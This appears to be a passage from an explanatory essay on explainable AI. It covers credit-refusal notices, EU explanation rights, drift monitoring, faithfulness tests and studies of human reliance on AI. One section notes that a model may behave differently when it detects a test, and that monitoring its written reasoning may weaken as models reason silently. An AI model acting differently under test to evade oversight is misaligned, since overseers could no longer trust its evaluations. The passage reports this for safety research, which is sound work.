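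Explanations were more useful for repairing models, where correction methods that used them generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

Banks review models more formally. Interviewees told Bhatt and colleagues that internal risk and legal teams had to audit every model before deployment, under US guidance that called for checking a model's conceptual soundness, monitoring it continually and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. They wanted to use explanations for the soundness check, and also to test whether small changes to an input caused unexpectedly large changes in the output. Such a test would catch the faulty loan model, score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·(2J − A). For an applicant with all three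 features, changing only the address history moves the score from 0.8 to 1.4. A reviewer would need permission to run the model, but not access to its formula.

The 15 experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) had successfully used explanations to find errors and check models for plausibility during development. But they had no clear, shared way to judge the explanation methods, which makes it hard to use an explanation as formal evidence for certifying a model.

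### Reasons for refusing credit

Once a US lender uses the model, it has to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan.

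The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

The commentary allows various ways of selecting reasons and describes two. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score was furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. These methods suit a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor. The loan model multiplies income by jobs, so neither factor has its own points, and the lender would need another method. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two examples, but does not define how similar they must be.

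Recent regulatory changes have not removed this duty. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2025 the regulator withdrew guidance confirming the duty for complex algorithms, but the underlying law and commentary still apply. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, but kept the notice requirement.

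### A bank's method for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works as follows:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors, using Shapley values.
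4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference can decide which reason comes first. Suppose a scorecard awards 1 point for each £1,000 of income and 2 points for each year in the current job, and the pass mark is 38. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one year in the job scores 32. Because the points simply add up, each factor's Shapley value is its shortfall against the reference:

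| Reference | Shortfall from income | Shortfall from time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the pass mark (£32,000, 4 years) | 2 | 6 |
| Strong applicant (£50,000, 6 years) | 20 | 10 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the pass mark suits this setting. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, partly to show them where they fell short. The commentary's first example also uses applicants who only just passed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. The argument is persuasive, although the commentary's second example shows that the rules permit other comparisons.

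How to treat factors that act together remains open. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing missed payments or inquiries would. And because the notice omits credit use, it would not help the applicant discover that the lender had recorded it wrongly.

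Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem. If approval requires both a high income and a steady job, and a loan applicant has neither, this method gives both factors a score of zero. Shapley values instead give each factor half the difference in the model's output between this applicant and an approved applicant who has both. The rules do not specify which ranking identifies the "principal" reasons.

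Shanklin and colleagues also rewrote the bank's rule as a test of a finished notice. The tester replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and calculates the correlation between the fall in the risk score and the share of the named factors in each group. With suitable weights for the groups, this test ranks notices of equal length exactly as the bank's procedure does. The bank's notices would therefore always score highest, so passing the test cannot show that the bank chose the right rule.

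### Explanation rights in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

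Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. People have this right when an organisation bases a decision about them on certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

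None of these US or EU provisions requires a measured test of faithfulness, such as a minimum comprehensiveness or fidelity score. The US commentary requires accurate reasons, and the EU court requires an account of what the company did, so a false explanation can break the rules. But the applicant usually cannot run the model and so has to rely on the lender, a regulator or a court to check the explanation.

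### Monitoring

Some of the data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted alerts when the data or the predictions drifted after deployment. One organisation could already measure how much each feature was drifting, but wanted to know which features mattered most to the model. This is a sensible use of importance scores. A fall in the number of applicants with long address histories would not affect any of the original loan model's decisions, but it could affect many decisions by a model that used A.

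Treating a change in importance scores as the alarm is riskier, because the change may come from the data, the model or the explainer. The table shows the permutation importance of each feature in the loan example, assuming that the model's scores are still correct probabilities of repayment.

| Situation | Income | Job | Address history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and applicants | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
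| 80% of applicants now have a high income | 0.058 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Retrained model uses A instead of J | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The second row uses the same model as before, but more applicants have the high income needed for a job to affect the model's output, so jobs matter more on average. Income matters less because it varies less. In the third row, the model has changed and the applicants are the same.

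Changing the explainer can have a similar effect. The successful applicant's marginal Shapley value for income was 0.225 when half the reference cases had a high income. If the operator replaces the reference cases with recent applicants, 80% of whom have a high income, the value falls to 0.09 for the same person and model.

To find the cause, the operator can keep a fixed set of cases and a fixed version of the explainer, including its reference and random seed. Running the old and new models on those cases isolates the effect of the model, running one model on old and new cases isolates that of the data, and changing only the explainer's settings isolates that of the explainer. An outside auditor can do part of this by resubmitting the same cases every month, because if a model that normally gives repeatable scores returns different ones, someone has changed it.

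Image models need particular care. The watermark experiment implies that a new logo on a scanner's pictures could raise the importance of that corner whether or not the model had learned to use it. Importance maps can also look normal when there is a real problem. In their 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its Integrated Gradients maps had a similarity of 0.69 to those from a network trained on clothing, although the two rankings of the pixels were unrelated. Someone glancing at the maps could miss that the model was unsuited to its inputs. It is safer to monitor the inputs and the error rate directly.

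A surrogate also needs checking again after every update, because its fidelity is measured against a particular model. The rule "approve if I and J" matches the original loan model on every possible input. Suppose the lender retrains, and the new model uses A instead of J. The rule still agrees with the new model on all past applicants, so repeating the old fidelity test would not detect the change. The lender has to repeat the check on recent applicants and on constructed cases in which A and J differ. The same check is needed when the applicants change but the model doesn't, unless the lender has proved that the surrogate and the model agree on every input.

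## Does passing these tests justify trust in a model's reasoning?

The lender's checks can show that an explanation is right about its model's scores. Relying on the model because of that explanation takes a longer inference, with five steps:

1. The explanation matches the model's behaviour on the inputs that someone tested.
2. It will also match on new inputs.
3. It describes the process by which the model produces its output.
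4. That process is sound, meaning that it uses relationships that hold for the cases the model will judge.
5. It is therefore reasonable to rely on the model.

### Which steps the tests support

The earlier loan model, score = 0.2 + 0.6·I·J, uses income and jobs but ignores address history. The explanation "it approves people with a high income and a long address history" passes the first step because it is true of every past applicant. It fails the second because the model would still approve someone with a high income and a steady job who had just moved house. The explanation "it approves people with a high income and a steady job" passes both steps because it holds for all eight possible inputs. It does not settle the third step, because it does not specify how the lender's computer calculates the score.

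Removing features, changing inputs and training surrogates all test whether an explanation matches the model's behavior on the tested cases. They support conclusions about new cases only if those cases resemble the tested ones, unless someone runs every input or proves a result for all of them. To test whether an explanation describes the model's internal computation, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and watch the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this, and their predictions were better for the next stage of a computation than for a long chain of stages.

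None of these tests covers the fourth step. Whether a steady job still predicts repayment during a recession depends on borrowers, and the lender can learn this only from repayment records. A faithful explanation helps by showing which relationship to check in those records.

The fifth step also depends on the stakes. Suppose 80% of approved applicants repay, as the model predicts, and the lender earns £10 on each loan that is repaid and loses £50 on each default. The lender then loses an average of £2 per approval (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2). It would therefore be wrong to approve everyone the model recommends, even if the explanation is faithful and the model is sound.

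Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a passed test should raise confidence in an explanation:

probability that it is right, after a pass = a·p / [a·p + b·(1 − p)]

Suppose an explanation has a 0.5 probability of being right before a test, and right explanations pass 95% of the time. If wrong explanations pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 0.90. If they pass 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.54. When the lender uses past applicants to decide between the explanation based on jobs and the one based on address history, both always pass, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many applicants it tests.

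### Using a readable model instead

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read, so that nobody has to infer how they work. Rudin wrote that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would itself be a readable model and would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it in any particular case.

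Close agreement also doesn't show which features the original model uses. Age and criminal history were correlated with race in all of Rudin's datasets on reoffending, so a rule based on race could predict a model's outputs fairly well even if the model never used race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks that inference is wrong, and would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

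The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to those that try to reproduce the whole model. For example, the explanation "The model ignores address history" is shorter than the loan formula and completely true, although nobody could calculate a score from it. The case for readable models depends mainly on whether they can be as accurate as opaque ones, not on whether explanations must be wrong.

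Rudin found that they often can when the data is a table of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms were within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

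- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error. COMPAS also takes no account of the seriousness of the current crime, which many judges may not know. With the three rules in front of them, they could see the omission for themselves.

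One objection to readable models is that they take more expertise and computing time to build. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions this costs less than a flawed model does. Another objection is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that raising your score on a well-designed credit model should mean becoming more creditworthy. This reply is convincing only if the model is sound. If a lender's model used address history, for example, people could raise their scores by not moving.

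There is less evidence for images and text. Rudin says developers can make image models readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but this is a weaker claim than the one about tabular data, where a person can follow the whole model.

Anyone can follow the calculation in a readable model, which settles the first three steps. The fourth remains open because a published formula can still be a bad one, but a reviewer can see the fault and argue about it.

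Rudin suggested two rules for governments. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes uses wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The milder rule is easier to defend because it would produce evidence about whether a particular use involves a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

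### Validated performance in medicine

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called current explanation methods a "false hope" for health care. They argued that explanations of individual decisions falsely reassure doctors. They said hospitals should thoroughly validate a model's performance instead, and did not ask for readable models.

*To explain or not to explain?*, which discusses software that advises doctors, collects several arguments on this side. Doctors would rather use information from trusted sources effectively than fully understand how those sources produced it. Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Doctors may also mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues said that post hoc explanations provide "ersatz understanding",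 in which people believe they understand the model better while the opaque model still makes the decision.

Heat maps for chest X-rays give some support to these worries. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* compared seven ways of making them, and all seven located disease significantly worse than human experts did. The maps may still have been faithful, since the network may have used some other part of the image, but doctors should not treat the highlighted area as the site of the disease.

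In a related example from Rudin, an image classifier's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on one photograph of a dog. Someone who saw only the husky map would have found it reassuring. An easy precaution is to also generate an explanation for a wrong answer.

*The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence* replies to Ghassemi and co-authors that performance figures cannot by themselves ensure fairness and reliability, and that people also need to be able to question how a model reached its result. A high average accuracy can hide low accuracy in one group, such as patients X-rayed with portable machines.

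Measuring accuracy separately for that group would expose the problem, but somebody has to think of dividing the patients that way. Explanations can suggest the division. Rudin cites a network that responded to the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and says that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed such a problem. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed why a heat map highlighting the word would be weak evidence of a fault, but the hospital could use the map to decide which comparison to make.

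Validation, like an explanation test, covers only patients similar to those in the study. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, people often turn to explanations to restore confidence when a model becomes unreliable in new settings, although the explanations are unstable and only partly faithful to the model. When a hospital has a new kind of patient, the model's results on those patients are better evidence than a convincing visual explanation.

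*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) takes a middle position. It proposes minimum standards that depend on the risks of each clinical situation. Under these standards, an explanation need not be exhaustive, but it must be sufficient for doctors and patients to understand what the model's output implies for care. The standards are sensible, but they concern how well people understand an explanation, so a hospital would still have to check separately that the explanation accurately describes the model.

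### Simplifications with known distortions

Scientists often explain things with statements they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but their interactions hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this example to answer Rudin, arguing that a simplified explanation should be judged by whether its distortions are harmless for the purpose.

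Some simplifying assumptions distort a model's results. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later had to drop the assumption.

To tell the two kinds of case apart, Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good simplification keeps the factors that make a difference to the result and distorts only the others. Sullivan turns it into rules that a tester could apply, including these two:

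- Map: the explanation and the model give the same output for every input, or e(x) = b(x) for all x.
- Elimination: removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged, or b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of those features.

For the successful loan applicant, an explanation that names only income and address history implies that the job is irrelevant. This explanation fails elimination, because removing the job lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2. As with the sufficiency test, an explanation can name extra features and still pass, so elimination works only together with Strevens's requirement to name the smallest set of features. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied elimination. The sufficiency test comes close, but it removes all the unnamed features at once, while elimination also considers removing every smaller group of them.

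An explanation can pass both rules and still be unsuitable for some purposes. The linear surrogate from earlier, g = 0.05 + 0.3·I + 0.3·J, passes both because it makes the same decisions as the loan model and also ignores address history. However, it treats income and jobs as separate contributions. This distortion is harmless if you want to know who will be approved, but it would mislead an applicant with a low income who asks how much a steady job would add to the score.

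Sullivan judges current methods unfavourably. In one comparison of methods that imitate an opaque model, even the best only approached 85% agreement with it, and LIME often did worse. Counterfactual explanations are problematic because they serve conflicting purposes. If race was the main reason a lender refused a loan, advice on how to get approved will omit it, since the applicant can't change it. Sullivan accepts the omission as long as the lender makes clear that the advice doesn't give the reasons for the decision.

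One remedy is to use several simplified explanations with different weaknesses, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Sullivan warns that nobody has a rule for weighing explanations that conflict, and that presenting several at once may confuse people who are not engineers.

The disagreement with Rudin depends on whether anyone knows where the distortions matter. Physicists know the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and can calculate the corrections, but developers seldom know as much about where a surrogate departs from a neural network. Sullivan's defence therefore covers only explanations that someone has tested for their intended use, and Rudin's objection still applies to the rest.

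### When predicting behaviour is enough

Many uses don't need the third step. A lender forecasting next month's approvals needs to predict decisions, and an applicant who asks whether getting a job would help needs one correct prediction about one changed input. Some writers go further and consider explanations unnecessary. They think evaluators should focus on whether the model is reliable, and Sullivan cites Durán and Jongsma, and London, among them.

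A model that behaves reliably in tests may not do so outside them, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Reading a language model's written reasoning is one safeguard, but in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, expects it to weaken as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason to inspect models' internal activity directly.

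In the same statement, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey says the team has moved from trying to understand networks' mechanisms completely to safety research that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. Some of its tools put a model's activations into words, like the one Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. That fits the results of Karvonen and colleagues, whose predictors did no better with this kind of tool than without it.

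Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which experiments can measure progress. Two leading teams now put most of their effort into goals short of the third step, though their decisions don't show that a full account of a large network is impossible.

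A tool may catch unsound reasoning in a model even if it cannot confirm that the model's reasoning is sound. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, "but failure to do so tells us little". Tests of the loan model have a similar asymmetry. If changing only the address history moves one applicant's score, the model must use address history, but finding no change for a thousand applicants does not rule this out unless they cover every combination of the other features.

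### Do explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

People rely on an AI system correctly if they follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones. An explanation can improve one and harm the other. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The study gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles, in which they chose the missing panel of a grid, and another 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. The AI's suggested answer was right for six questions in each set. In each experiment, groups of 20 saw different kinds of help, including a language model's explanation or the AI's probability for each option.

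| Task and help | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected 13 of the 80 wrong answers they were shown, while people who saw probabilities corrected 30. The revised version of the paper, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the difference in error correction across the kinds of help was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The first version had presented the result as strong evidence that explanations hide errors, but it gave the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy. Each group had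 only 20 people, so the result is more a reason to run a larger study than a basis for designing software.

Explanations did best on every measure for the LSAT questions, and the gain in accuracy was large. The significance test for error correction again repeats the figures for accuracy, so it adds little. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. They also note that the model, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities all differed between the two experiments. On the LSAT, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which would make its probabilities a poor warning of errors.

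How these kinds of help compare depends on how often the AI is right. In these experiments,

overall accuracy = 0.6 × share of right answers followed + 0.4 × share of wrong answers corrected

If the AI had been right on 90% of the puzzles and people had followed and corrected it at the same rates as they actually did, people given explanations would have scored 77.4% and people given probabilities 72.0%, reversing the order of the two groups. Either group would have scored 90% by accepting every answer.

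Cohen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Hong and Roth's participants likewise gained far more confidence than accuracy.

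Other experiments found no such effect on confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explanations changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants were more confident when the system's certainty was higher. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations about fairness and 56.6% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. These rates combine agreement with right and wrong advice, so they can't show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

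*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that may account for some of these differences. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text, but checking a written description of a visual pattern may take almost as much work as solving the puzzle. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's also reduces over-reliance, even without an explanation.

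A loan officer who reads "refused because there is no steady job" can easily check whether the applicant has a steady job, but it is harder to check whether this was the model's real reason or whether the applicant would have repaid. An explanation may therefore help the officer catch errors in the file but not errors in the model.

These studies provide little evidence about the value of faithfulness itself. Cohen and colleagues showed people the language model's explanations as it wrote them, whether or not they were faithful. A more direct experiment would give some people explanations that passed a test of faithfulness and others equally fluent explanations that failed it, then compare how often each group rejected the AI's mistakes.

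### When the owner supplies the explanation

A model's owner can make its explanations misleading. An auditor should therefore test the owner's explanations by running the model directly on unannounced test cases.

The auditor also has to confirm that the audited model is the one the owner uses, for instance by rerunning a random sample of past decisions. If the audited model would have decided 5% of past cases differently from the record, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can also check repayment records for different groups of borrowers, which doesn't depend on any explanation.

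Sullivan suggests using several kinds of explanation together. This suits auditors better than customers, because auditors have the time and training to investigate when the explanations conflict. Using several kinds also makes it less likely that one form of manipulation will affect every explanation auditors see.

Some models are unreadable only because their owners keep them secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS appears from its documentation to be one of them. If it were published, courts could check the calculation for each defendant without a post hoc explanation.
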